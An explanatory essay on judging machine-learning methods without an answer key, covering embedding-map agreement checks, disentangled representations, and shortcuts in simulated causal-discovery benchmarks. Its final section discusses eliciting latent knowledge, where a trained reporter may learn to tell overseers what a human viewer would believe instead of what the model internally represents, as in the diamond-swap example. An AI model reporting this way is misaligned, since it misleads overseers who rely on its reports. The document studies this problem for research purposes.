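Since the search's own score can mislead, Yin and colleagues propose a different check. To judge a map between one vision network and one language network, they fit reference maps using only other networks. They combine the reference maps' matches by vote to assign each image a caption, then measure the fraction of images for which the tested map gives the same caption. This requires several vision networks and several language networks, but no image–text pairs.

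The check worked well on COCO, where 124 of 161 maps had failed. A randomly chosen good map had higher agreement than a randomly chosen failed one about 97% of the time, while the search's own score ranked the good map higher about 87% of the time. The check also gave a correct warning on radiology images, where agreement was 0.0004, close to the 0.0002 expected by chance.

Agreement with the reference maps should be treated with some caution because the maps share training data, and some of them share networks. They could therefore contain the same error, which would count against a correct map or in favor of a wrong one. Errors with a common cause might coincide even among thousands of captions, where independent errors rarely would.

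A user also needs to know how much agreement is enough. Yin and colleagues used the true COCO pairs to set a threshold of 0.0207, so a map has to agree with the vote on about 2% of items. This threshold separated failed maps from successful ones on the English and Chinese sentences, where failed maps scored at most 0.0028 and successful ones at least 0.077. On SPC, DCI and DOCCI combined, it flagged 13 of 20 correct maps as failures. The reference maps for that data may have been poorer, which lowers the agreement of every map.

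A false alarm does less harm than a missed failure, because a user who discards a correct map loses only the work that went into it. But this user would have discarded most of the correct maps without learning that they were correct. A lower threshold would keep more of them, but the user would need the true pairs to decide how low to set it without accepting failed maps.

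## Recovering the factors behind images

Matching two networks means connecting two sets of vectors that nobody can read, but in *disentanglement* one side of the mapping is a short, readable list of *factors*, such as an object's shape, size and position. A program draws thousands of images from these factors. A network receives only the images and has to describe each one with a handful of numbers, with a separate number for each factor. The factor values are a complete and error-free answer key, because the designers chose them before the program drew the images.

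Researchers would like to use these methods on images whose factors nobody has listed. Most of the methods are versions of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a network with two halves. The encoder turns an image x into a few noisy numbers z, and the decoder tries to redraw the image from them. One popular version, the β-VAE, trains both halves to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − β D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

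The formula is a key-free score whose first term is high when the redrawn images are accurate. D is the same divergence that de Blanc used, and here it penalises the encoder when its output q(z | x) strays from p(z), a separate standard bell curve for each number. A β above 1 forces the encoder to describe each image more economically, in the hope that the most economical description is a list of the image's factors.

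Researchers often grade the result against the key with the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each factor, they find the two numbers in the representation that carry the most information about it, subtract the smaller amount from the larger, and divide by the factor's entropy, which is the most information any number could carry about it. MIG is the average of these values over all factors. It is 1 when each factor has one number that determines it and no other number carries information about it.

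### Rotating the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can succeed at this task on arbitrary data. Their theorem applies to two or more statistically independent factors, with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z.

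The idea is easiest to see with two factors, size s and position p, that each follow a standard bell curve. Define

u = (s + p)/√2 and v = (p − s)/√2.

A scatter plot of s against p is a round cloud, and u and v are the coordinates of its points after rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The cloud looks the same from every angle, so u and v, like s and p, are independent and follow standard bell curves.

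Let G be the program that draws an image from s and p. A second program, G′(u, v) = G((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2), draws the same images equally often. If the designers had used G′, the true factors would be u and v, and a representation that separates size from position would mix u with v. A method given only the images cannot determine which program made them, so it must get the factors wrong for at least one of the two programs. Rotating s and p by other angles gives more such programs.

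The same problem arises when the factors have other distributions. If s and p are spread evenly over a square, a simple rotation would be detectable because it would move the corners. The proof therefore stretches each factor separately into a bell curve, rotates, and then undoes the stretch. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, so more images would not help. Infinitely many wrong mappings tie with the right one here, whereas the three rooms had only one.

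The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it does not show that disentanglement is hopeless in practice, as the paper acknowledges. Real images may have structure that a method can exploit. For example, one knob in G′ both enlarges an object and shifts it, which seems unnatural, and a method that prefers simpler programs would choose G. But this works only if the method's preference happens to be right for the data. A good benchmark score shows that it was right for the benchmark.

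### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested the existing methods. They trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of VAE at six strengths of the extra penalty on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. They scored each model with six measures that use the key.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

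Anyone using these methods therefore has to pick a good run, just as a thief with several trained embedding translators had to pick a good translator. The researchers checked whether quantities computed without the key, including the accuracy of the redrawn images and the training objective, could help with this choice. They found some correlations with the key-based scores but no clear pattern. They also criticise the practice of trying several settings and reporting that one did well, because this shows that a good model exists but not how to find it.

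A user might instead tune a method on a data set that has a key and then use the same settings on one that doesn't. To test this, the researchers picked the method and penalty strength that scored best for one seed on one data set and one measure. They then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen model, using a new random seed. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice.

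| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as wins, so useless advice would score slightly above 50%. Even when settings were chosen using the known factors of the same data set, they lost to a random pick about one time in five because of the random seed. On a new dataset, they kept less than a third of their advantage. Settings carried over well between dSprites (a collection of simple white shapes) and a version of it with random colours, but that is encouraging only for someone whose own images are nearly identical to the benchmark's.

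A year later, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, adding a seventh measure and a data set of real photographs of a robot arm. The results were nearly the same: 81.9% with nothing changed, 59.6% on another data set and 52.7% with both changed.

Changing the measure hurts about as much as changing the images, which suggests that the measures reflect different ideas of a good answer. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally well disentangled. The first scores higher on MIG, by 0.66 to 0.33, but the second scores higher on another standard measure, by 0.94 to 0.77. So designers who know every factor exactly can still lack an agreed way to score the answers.

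The conditions were also easier than most users could expect. Nearly all the images were synthetic and varied in a few independent factors, each with a fixed set of values. In ordinary photographs, factors are often correlated, as hair length is with gender.

### Ranking runs by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* with a way to choose among runs without labels. They assume that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from each other. If so, a run that agrees with many others is probably a good one.

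Their procedure trains many models with different seeds and compares them in pairs. For each pair it fills a table R, in which R(a, b) says how strongly number a in one model tracks number b in the other, ignoring sign. The score for the pair is

(1 / (d₁ + d₂)) [ Σ_b m_b² / Σ_a R(a, b) + Σ_a m_a² / Σ_b R(a, b) ],

where m_b is the largest entry in column b, m_a is the largest entry in row a, and d₁ and d₂ count the numbers in each model that carry information. (Numbers that carry none drop out of the outer sums.) Two models that have learned the same factors in a different order get a score of 1. If each number in one model is a blend of several in the other, the score is low. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

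The researchers tested this on 5,400 models, many of them trained earlier by Locatello and colleagues. On the two data sets with complete keys, the rank correlation between their score and four key-based measures averaged 0.54 when they compared only runs with the same settings, and 0.60 when they compared all runs. The key-based measures correlated with one another at 0.67 on average. A user without a key can therefore get a ranking that agrees with these measures almost as well as they agree with one another, which is a real advance on the key-free quantities that Locatello and colleagues had tried. Individual correlations varied, though. For one type of VAE, the score's correlation with MIG was 0.81 on one data set and 0.40 on the other.

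Agreement between runs also predicted how fairly a classifier built on the representation treated different groups, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the key-based measures.

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't detect one good model among many bad ones, and that it tends to favour models that find only some of the factors, because those models are often cleaner.

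A more basic worry is that runs can agree and all be wrong. We expect good runs to agree because of an earlier proof by Rolínek and colleagues about how VAEs are built. A VAE adds noise to each number separately, which pushes it to line up its numbers with directions that have separate effects on the image. Runs settle on the same directions when the images make one set clearly the most efficient to encode, but these need not be the directions in the key. If a collection of images made u and v more efficient to encode than size and position, successful training runs would agree on u and v, and the ranking would put those runs at the top.

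In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) built image collections with this property. They took the most and least disentangled of several β-VAE runs, then trained a network to make small changes to the images that would favour the less disentangled representation. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, no pixel changed by more than 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every image kept its original factors. The β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same size did not lower the score (0.66).

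These changes were deliberate, and there is no reason to expect natural data to be arranged to hinder a VAE. Duan and colleagues explicitly assume "non-adversarial" data. But the experiment shows that the earlier success depended on a convenient feature of the benchmark images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real images reliably have that feature.

Duan and colleagues partly reject the premise that there is one correct description of the images. For example, colour can be described by amounts of red, green and blue or by hue and saturation, and a model that learns one description will lose marks if the answer key uses the other. Under their score, a model can do well with either. This is sensible for someone who wants any convenient description of the images, but less so for someone who already wants to recover particular factors.

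*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses Duan and colleagues' ranking to choose settings for a method that looks for concepts inside language models. Duan and colleagues had warned that agreement between good runs may not hold outside the VAEs they studied, so their tests on images lend only modest support to this use.

### Breaking the tie

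The theorem assumes that a method is given only separate images. Extra information can make the problem identifiable, as the sticking door did for the three rooms.

Suppose the images are frames of a video in which size changes slowly and position changes fast. The correlation between consecutive frames is 0.9 for size and 0.1 for position, and the two factors remain independent of each other. Then u in one frame and v in the next have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so a method that looks for numbers that stay independent over time can reject u and v. If size and position changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero and the method could no longer reject them.

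*Weak supervision* can also rule out the rotated version. A researcher might supply pairs of images that differ in just one factor, without saying which. When only the size changes, s changes and p does not, but in the rotated version u and v both change.

Researchers have turned several such ideas into theorems, two of which Zietlow and colleagues describe. The one by Khemakhem and colleagues uses an extra label for each image, such as a time stamp. The one by Klindt and colleagues, which underlies their SlowVAE, assumes that few factors change much from one frame to the next. When Zietlow and colleagues ran SlowVAE on their altered images, its MIG fell from 0.53 to 0.13, which suggests that it had relied mostly on the same convenient feature as the β-VAE, despite its theorem. PCL, a method that also uses time but is not a VAE, scored about the same on both sets of images (0.44 before the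 change and 0.47 after).

In June 2026, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that the factors can be identifiable with no labels or time structure at all. Their main assumption is that each factor changes the image in a direction orthogonal to the others:

(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j,

where f draws the image. They add a technical condition on how factors interact. One version of the theorem requires independent factors, and the other allows dependent ones if their ranges are bounded and every combination of values is possible. The method then recovers the factors up to their order and the scale on which it measures each one.

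The paper overstates this by presenting it as a challenge to the impossibility result. Locatello and colleagues had said that success requires assumptions about the data, and Simon and colleagues supply some. The pair of bell curves remains unsolvable, because the first version allows at most one such factor and the second excludes unbounded factors.

Their main experiments, with 720 models, used artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. Models with the orthogonality constraint often came close to recovering the factors exactly, while those without it failed despite fitting the data equally well. On Shapes3D, the researchers also removed the part of a β-VAE that encourages orthogonality, and its MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06. This is good evidence about why VAEs succeed on these images.

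Whether the orthogonality assumption holds can depend on how the designer defines the factors in the key. Suppose an image shows a white disc on a black background. Growing the disc brightens pixels all around its edge, while moving it right brightens the right edge and darkens the left. If these two changes are multiplied pixel by pixel and added up, the total is zero, so size and position are orthogonal. But this is true only if "position" means the disc's centre. If the designer recorded the left edge instead, growing the disc with that edge fixed would also move its centre to the right, and the two effects would overlap. A method that requires orthogonality would find the centre, so it would score worse against a key that listed left edges, even though the images are the same.

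### A real device with known settings

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, note that researchers mostly test methods of this kind on synthetic data that fits the methods' own assumptions. They instead used a physical tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. The factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they know the values behind every real photograph. An ordinary network trained with those values could recover the factors from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

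They tested three methods that get extra help of different kinds, and none recovered the factors consistently.

The first method receives sets of images in which the experimenters have shifted one factor at a time. Its outputs had an average correlation with the true factors of 0.891 on images from a simulator of the tunnel and 0.285 on the real photographs. The simulated and real images look much alike to a person, and the main difference is that the simulator has no noise. Noise violates the method's assumption that the same settings always produce the same image.

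A second method receives two views of the same scene and should recover the factors they share. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of the views came from a sensor that measured the angle almost perfectly.

The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which each step is labeled with the factor that the experimenters changed. It did badly even on simulated images, so noise can't be the main cause. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the training or the assumptions caused the failure. CITRIS had done well on other synthetic images, but its developers had used the true factors to choose among models during training. Gamella and colleagues did not, because a user would not have them, and this may explain some of the difference in results.

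They argue that "only a negative result is truly informative" on such a simple device. That is a little too strong, since a pass would at least show that a method tolerates real cameras and sensors. But they are right that it would not guarantee success elsewhere.

Choosing models with the key remains common. *L-VAE* (2025) picks the settings for its new kind of VAE and for competing methods by their best score on a key-based measure. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) does much the same on its synthetic data, calls the practice "oracle validation", and describes selection without labels as a significant open problem. The second paper's stated purpose is to compare what the methods can do, and giving them all the same help is a fair way to do that, but a user without the key should expect lower scores.

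## Recovering causal structure from simulated data

In *causal discovery*, a method receives measurements of several variables and has to work out which ones cause which. The withheld answer is a graph of these causes rather than a mapping between the states of two models. This case shows more exactly than any other how methods come to fit the program that generates their tests, because researchers have identified particular patterns that such programs leave in the data, measured their strength, and built trivial methods that exploit them.

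The graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the start. Few real systems have a graph that experts agree on, so researchers mostly simulate. A program places arrows at random among, say, 50 variables. It gives each arrow a random weight, often between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5, and computes each variable as

Xⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ Xₖ + Nⱼ,

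where the sum runs over the direct causes of Xⱼ, and Nⱼ is noise that affects Xⱼ directly. The method sees perhaps 1,000 draws of all 50 variables, but not the graph. A common score, the structural Hamming distance, counts the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to correct the method's answer.

The hard part is recovering the direction of each causal link. If the noise follows bell curves of unknown width, A → B and B → A can produce exactly the same data, so the two graphs fit equally well, like the two mappings of the three rooms. In larger graphs, the data can rule out some directions. For example, if A and B both cause C and have no other connection, they are uncorrelated, which would be very unlikely if A caused C and C caused B. The graphs that still fit equally well form a *Markov equivalence class*, and without further assumptions a method can only guess among them.

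In 2018, however, a method called NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs almost completely. It replaced the usual search through separate graphs with the kind of smooth optimisation used to train neural networks. NOTEARS and its successor GOLEM did well even where theory guaranteed recovery of only the equivalence class.

### Two variables and a change of units

Suppose A is pure noise with variance 1, and B = A + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1, so B has variance 2. NOTEARS selects the graph with the smallest total squared error. Each variable adds to this total the variance that its causes in that graph don't explain, which is all of its variance if it has no causes. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so the method correctly picks A → B.

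Suppose both variables are lengths in metres, and someone records A in centimetres instead. A's variance becomes 10,000. The total is now 10,001 for A → B and 5,002 for B → A, so the method now picks B → A, although only the unit of A has changed.

With two variables, this criterion always points the arrow from the lower variance to the higher, as Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, proved. If the arrow from A to B has weight w, the answer is right when

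(1 − w²) Var(N_A) < Var(N_B).

Suppose A has no causes of its own and affects B with weight w. B then has a higher variance than A whenever the absolute value of w is greater than 1 or B's noise is at least as large as A's. With the usual ranges for weights and noise, this happens more than 93% of the time. Variance tends to keep increasing further along the arrows.

Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower variance to a higher one:

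v = [ Σₖ Σ_{i→j ∈ Eᵏ} inc(Var(Xᵢ), Var(Xⱼ)) ] / [ Σₖ Σ_{i→j ∈ Eᵏ} 1 ].

Here Eᵏ is the set of pairs connected by a path of k arrows, and inc is 1 if the first variance is smaller, ½ if they are equal and 0 if the first is larger. In a chain A → B → C with variances 1, 3 and 2, variance increases from A to B and from A to C but not from B to C, so v is 2/3. Sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order when v = 1 and does no better than a random order when v = 0.5.

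### A method that only sorts

In the standard linear simulations, varsortability averaged above 0.94. A baseline called sortnregress exploits this by listing the variables in order of increasing variance, then using regression to decide which earlier variables each one depends on. It determines the direction of the arrows from the variance order alone. On random graphs of 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM.

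The researchers then standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation so that every variance was 1. This changes the units but not the true graph. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise went from excellent to poor, and no longer recovered even the equivalence class. A GOLEM variant that allows unequal noise improved, but it didn't recover the class either. Sortnregress necessarily fell to the level of a random order, because the variances it sorts by were now all equal. Older methods such as PC, which tests whether variables are independent, don't depend on the units.

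Nobody seems to have planned this. Drawing every weight and noise level independently looks like a neutral choice, and the squared error is a standard criterion supported by theorems. Any number of fresh graphs from the same recipe would have had the same pattern, so reusing a fixed test set was not the cause. The test could therefore support a strong claim about the benchmark family while providing very little evidence about data in arbitrary units.

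Varsortability was 0.57 on real measurements of 11 proteins in human cells, where methods are scored against a consensus graph of 17 arrows. No method dominated, and most did about as well as a random order or a graph with no arrows.

The same pattern had already helped to win the Causality 4 Climate competition at NeurIPS 2019, which asked entrants to find causal links in realistic and semi-realistic climate data. In *Causal structure learning from time series*, the winners, Weichwald, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), describe simple programs that predict the present from the past by linear regression and rank possible links by the size of the coefficients. The programs came first in 18 of the 34 categories and a close second in 13. Their accuracy dropped considerably when the team normalised the data or ranked links by statistical significance instead.

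To find out why, the winners simulated graphs in which variance rose along the causal order, stayed level or fell. Raw coefficients did better than significance tests when variance rose, about as well when it stayed level and worse when it fell. The winners don't recommend leaving data unnormalised in general, but they say scale may be informative when every variable has the same natural unit, such as air pressure at different places. That is reasonable, although a shared unit doesn't guarantee that scale is informative. In Reisach and colleagues' counterexample, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the effect may vary less than the cause.

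### Patterns that survive standardisation

Standardising makes the variances equal but does not change the correlations. The table extends the earlier example to a chain A → B → C → D in which every weight and every noise variance is 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, raw data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Variance, standardised data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with its cause, raw or standardised | – | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
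| Correlation with its cause, each variable standardised before it affects the next | – | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As variance accumulates down the chain, each variable's own noise makes up a smaller share of its variance, so the correlations between neighbouring variables grow. In the 2021 paper, Reisach and colleagues turned this into a rule that the chain runs in the direction in which correlations grow. The rule was right for 73% of standardised chains of three variables and about 97% of chains of ten. With Gaussian noise, a chain running the other way can fit the data just as well, so fit alone can't determine the direction. The rule works because the simulator rarely draws the weights that the reversed chain would need.

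For graphs in general, Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, use the fraction of a variable's variance that all the other variables together can explain:

R² = 1 − Var(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | all others]) / Var(Xⱼ).

*R²-sortability* is varsortability with R² in place of variance. R² provably approaches 1 at the end of a long chain if the average logarithm of the weights' absolute values is above zero. That average is about 0.16 when the absolute values are spread evenly over the customary range of 0.5 to 2, so the condition is met. Sorting by R² matched or beat established methods on standardised data when R²-sortability was close to 1.

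R²-sortability on the protein data was 0.82, so this pattern may not be limited to simulated data. Sorting by R² still gave poor results, with 14.4 errors on average, compared with 16.2 for a random order and 17 for an empty graph. PC did best, with 11.4 errors.

The last row of the table shows a repair from *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues, 2024), which standardises each variable as soon as the simulator generates it, before it can affect the next one. The correlations then stay level along the chain, and the data look the same from either end. For graphs without loops (ignoring the direction of the arrows), the paper proves that linear data generated this way reveal no more than the equivalence class, even to someone who knows the range of the weights, whereas data standardised only after the simulation sometimes reveal more.

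Ormaniec and colleagues also report that data from their simulator are mostly not R²-sortable, but this seems to depend on the settings. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025), which introduces another redesigned simulator, found that R² tends to fall along the causal order in data from both simulators. A method could exploit this just as well by sorting variables from highest to lowest R². In 2026, by contrast, a group including Reisach and Weichwald found high R²-sortability in data from Ormaniec and colleagues' simulator.

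### Was variance the right explanation?

Two of GOLEM's developers were among those who answered the criticism. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, give a three-variable example in which varsortability is 1 but a wrong graph has a smaller squared error than the right one. NOTEARS, GOLEM and an exhaustive search all returned that wrong graph. Such cases occupy a region of positive volume in the space of possible weights and noise levels, so they don't depend on exact values. In other cases, varsortability is low and the right graph has the smallest error.

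Their explanation is that the squared-error criterion has a guarantee when all the noise variances are nearly equal, and standardising makes them unequal. In random 50-variable graphs with equal noise variances, standardising made the largest about 2,000 times the smallest. On this account, the theory would lead one to expect the collapse.

This corrects the explanation but doesn't help someone with real data much, because nearly equal noise also comes from the simulator and is also destroyed by a change of units. Under both explanations, the methods' success depended on knowing the right scale.

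Ng and colleagues found two further ways in which their field's methods had come to suit the tests. The first concerns the GOLEM variant for unequal noise. When started from an empty graph, it made about 120 errors on data with a varsortability of 0.97, while the empty graph alone would have had 50. It had done well in the original paper because it started from the output of the equal-noise version, which worked on those simulations. When they started it from the output of an older method, it did well whether or not the data were standardised.

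The second is a cut-off. These methods delete any arrow whose estimated weight is below 0.3, and the customary simulator never draws a weight smaller than 0.5. When the true weights were half or a quarter of the usual size, with a million observations, the cut-off removed real arrows and so increased the number of errors. Ng and colleagues say the cut-off may build in knowledge of the simulator's range, which makes comparisons with other methods not completely fair. The developers could have chosen 0.3 without looking at any answer key, just by keeping a setting that worked.

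### Marks in the graph itself

All these repairs change the weights or the noise. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) looks at the random graph instead. It defines a variable's *relatives* as the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything downstream of any of these. If x causes y, every cause of x is also a cause of y, so y has at least as many relatives as x. For example, if A and B both cause C, then A and B have two relatives each and C has three.

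A method can estimate these numbers by counting, for each variable, how many others it is noticeably correlated with. Sorting variables by that count worked very well on graphs with one or two arrows per variable, the most common choice in the literature. On moderately sparse graphs from three redesigned simulators, it did at least as well as sorting by R². The underlying pattern is a property of the graph, so no choice of weights could remove it.

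This isn't cheating, though. The same paper proves that if the number of relatives rises along every arrow, the true graph is the only member of its equivalence class, so the arrows' directions are identifiable in the ordinary way. Real graphs may not follow this pattern, and they vary widely in how close they come. Sorting by relatives would be no better than chance on the protein graph (0.50), but nearly perfect on the graph of a full production line (0.96).

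The researchers also propose copying a graph across many time steps, with arrows pointing only forward in time. If each variable in the original graph is influenced, directly or indirectly, by the variables it influences, almost all the later variables have the same relatives, and the pattern fades as the number of steps grows. They leave open how to choose the weights in such graphs. Simulated time series can also contain the oldest pattern, varsortability. *Composable Causality* (2026), an audit of a time-series benchmark, measured a varsortability of 0.93 among variables at the same moment. Sorting them by variance gave an F1 score (which combines missed and false arrows, with 1 as perfect) of 0.93, against 0.99 for DYNOTEARS, a method related to NOTEARS.

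### Removing a pattern or moving it

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) conjecture in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that such patterns can be "only relocated". For example, standardising variables during generation also confines the weights to a smaller range. More of the real dependences then become too weak to detect in a limited sample, which disadvantages methods that look for dependences.

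One of their experiments shows that the choice of graph alone can change which method wins. FLOP is a leading method that aims only at the equivalence class, so they had it pick a graph from that class at random. DirectLiNGAM aims at the full graph and relies on non-Gaussian noise, which the data had. FLOP won on random graphs, because their equivalence classes are usually so small that a random pick loses little accuracy. On chains of 50 variables, whose equivalence class contains 50 graphs, FLOP found the links but guessed their directions, and DirectLiNGAM won. A researcher who tested only on random graphs would have recommended FLOP for chains too.

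The conjecture is plausible, but replacing one pattern with another can still be progress. Success that depends on variance disappears when the units change, so a test that excludes it is better for almost any use. The case against the later patterns is weaker, because some real systems may have rising R² or rising numbers of relatives, and a simulator without these patterns would then resemble those systems less. Kugler and colleagues suggest treating sortability as an assumption that a method may use openly, and varying it gradually to find where each method fails.

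Some recent work has moved in this direction. *CausalProfiler* (2025), a benchmark generator, has users specify the distribution of causal models it samples from. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) compares its method with sorting by variance and by R², and the method beats the variance baseline in three of four simulated settings. The paper also reports that both kinds of sortability are low on a collection of real-world graphs. However, in Reisach and colleagues' 2026 tests, DAGMA, a 2022 successor to NOTEARS, was competitive only on unstandardised data.

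Readers can use a benchmark's reported sortability to see what the benchmark made easy, but not to judge whether their own data are similar. Anyone can calculate the variances and R² values of real data and sort the variables by them, but checking whether that order agrees with the causal one requires knowing the true graph.

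## Reading off what a language model knows

Whoever writes a causal simulator knows every arrow in its graphs, so the answer key can cover any test question about them. An answer key for language models, the networks behind chatbots, can include only what its writers know. These models have learned from more text than anyone could read, and people would most like to ask them about things nobody can check. But a model's written answers may reflect what people tend to say or approve of rather than what the network has inferred.

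Researchers therefore also try to read facts from the numbers inside the network, which requires mapping those numbers to statements people understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This map is the φ of the ontological crisis, with a person's world model in place of the agent's old one.

### Two reporters that agree on every checkable question

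Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It contains a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out whichever actions lead to predicted footage people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake while the footage still looks fine. The predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without representing the swap internally, and the problem is how to get this information out.

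The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions in words. People supply the training answers for situations simple enough to judge with confidence. This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and converts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those records for a diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

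The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Key written by people watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A robber tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, unseen | No | No | Yes | Yes |

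Both reporters get full marks on the first three rows, and thousands more questions like those would not separate them. Their answers differ on the fourth row, but the answer key is wrong there, so the direct translator would lose marks. If the designers leave such cases out, the two reporters tie. This tie comes from the limits of the people who write the key, whereas the tie in the three rooms came from a symmetry of the world.

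Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into theorems. They call an answer y to a question about Y honest if the agent itself considers no other value more probable, given what it observes:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every alternative ŷ,

where the probabilities are the agent's own. An evaluator, meanwhile, rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator.

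The second theorem assumes that the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training. The result depends mainly on this assumption, which makes the simulator a possible outcome almost by definition. We therefore can't be certain that training will avoid a simulator, but the theorem doesn't establish whether simulators would be common or rare. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network instead of judging only its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues made the problem easier in one respect by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. It would be harder if their world models didn't match.

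### Worst cases and experiments

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that would do as well in training as the good one. Unless the builder can show that this scenario is inconsistent or that training would favour the good reporter, the proposal fails, however unlikely the scenario is.

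In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer answers incorrectly, but one that simulates an extremely thorough person, who checks all hundred, answers correctly. The better key therefore rules out the first reporter but gives the second the same score as the direct translator, even though the second would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

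Other rounds try to select the direct translator over the human simulator without a key, by favouring some property that the translator ought to have. One proposal penalises complicated reporters, on the grounds that a simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason. The breaker answers with a very large predictor that describes the room in terms of fundamental physics. Translating from fields to atoms to molecules to people could then take a more complicated reporter than simulating a human viewer. A penalty on slow reporters holds up better, since a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave that idea open. In the hardest cases, nothing in the best predictor clearly corresponds to a diamond, so even someone who could inspect all of it would not know how to label the examples.

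They demand so much because a method that works on systems about as capable as people might fail soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Simple imagined cases also let them reject a bad idea without waiting for an experiment.

Experiments are useful because a possible failure may still be unlikely. Christiano and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious which of the two reporters training would find, and researchers can investigate this in existing networks. Real training also falls short of the perfect optimisation in Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, so a network that learned from slightly flawed answers might still turn out honest. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that even a method no more accurate than existing sources can help if it makes its mistakes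 on different questions.

These are good reasons to run experiments, but an experiment needs a key, and so it has the limitation that the table shows.

### An overseer who knows less than the designers

One way around this is to simulate an overseer who knows less than the designers. The designers can then include questions that would fool the overseer and still know the right answers. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues did this with measurements that could be wrong. They trained methods only on cases where the measurements were accurate, then scored the methods on how well they predicted the real outcome.

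In December 2023, an OpenAI team led by Collin Burns published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used a small language model to supervise a larger one. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2, then graded it against the true answers. GPT-4 did better than the smaller model. With an extra training term that encouraged confident disagreement with the smaller model's answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

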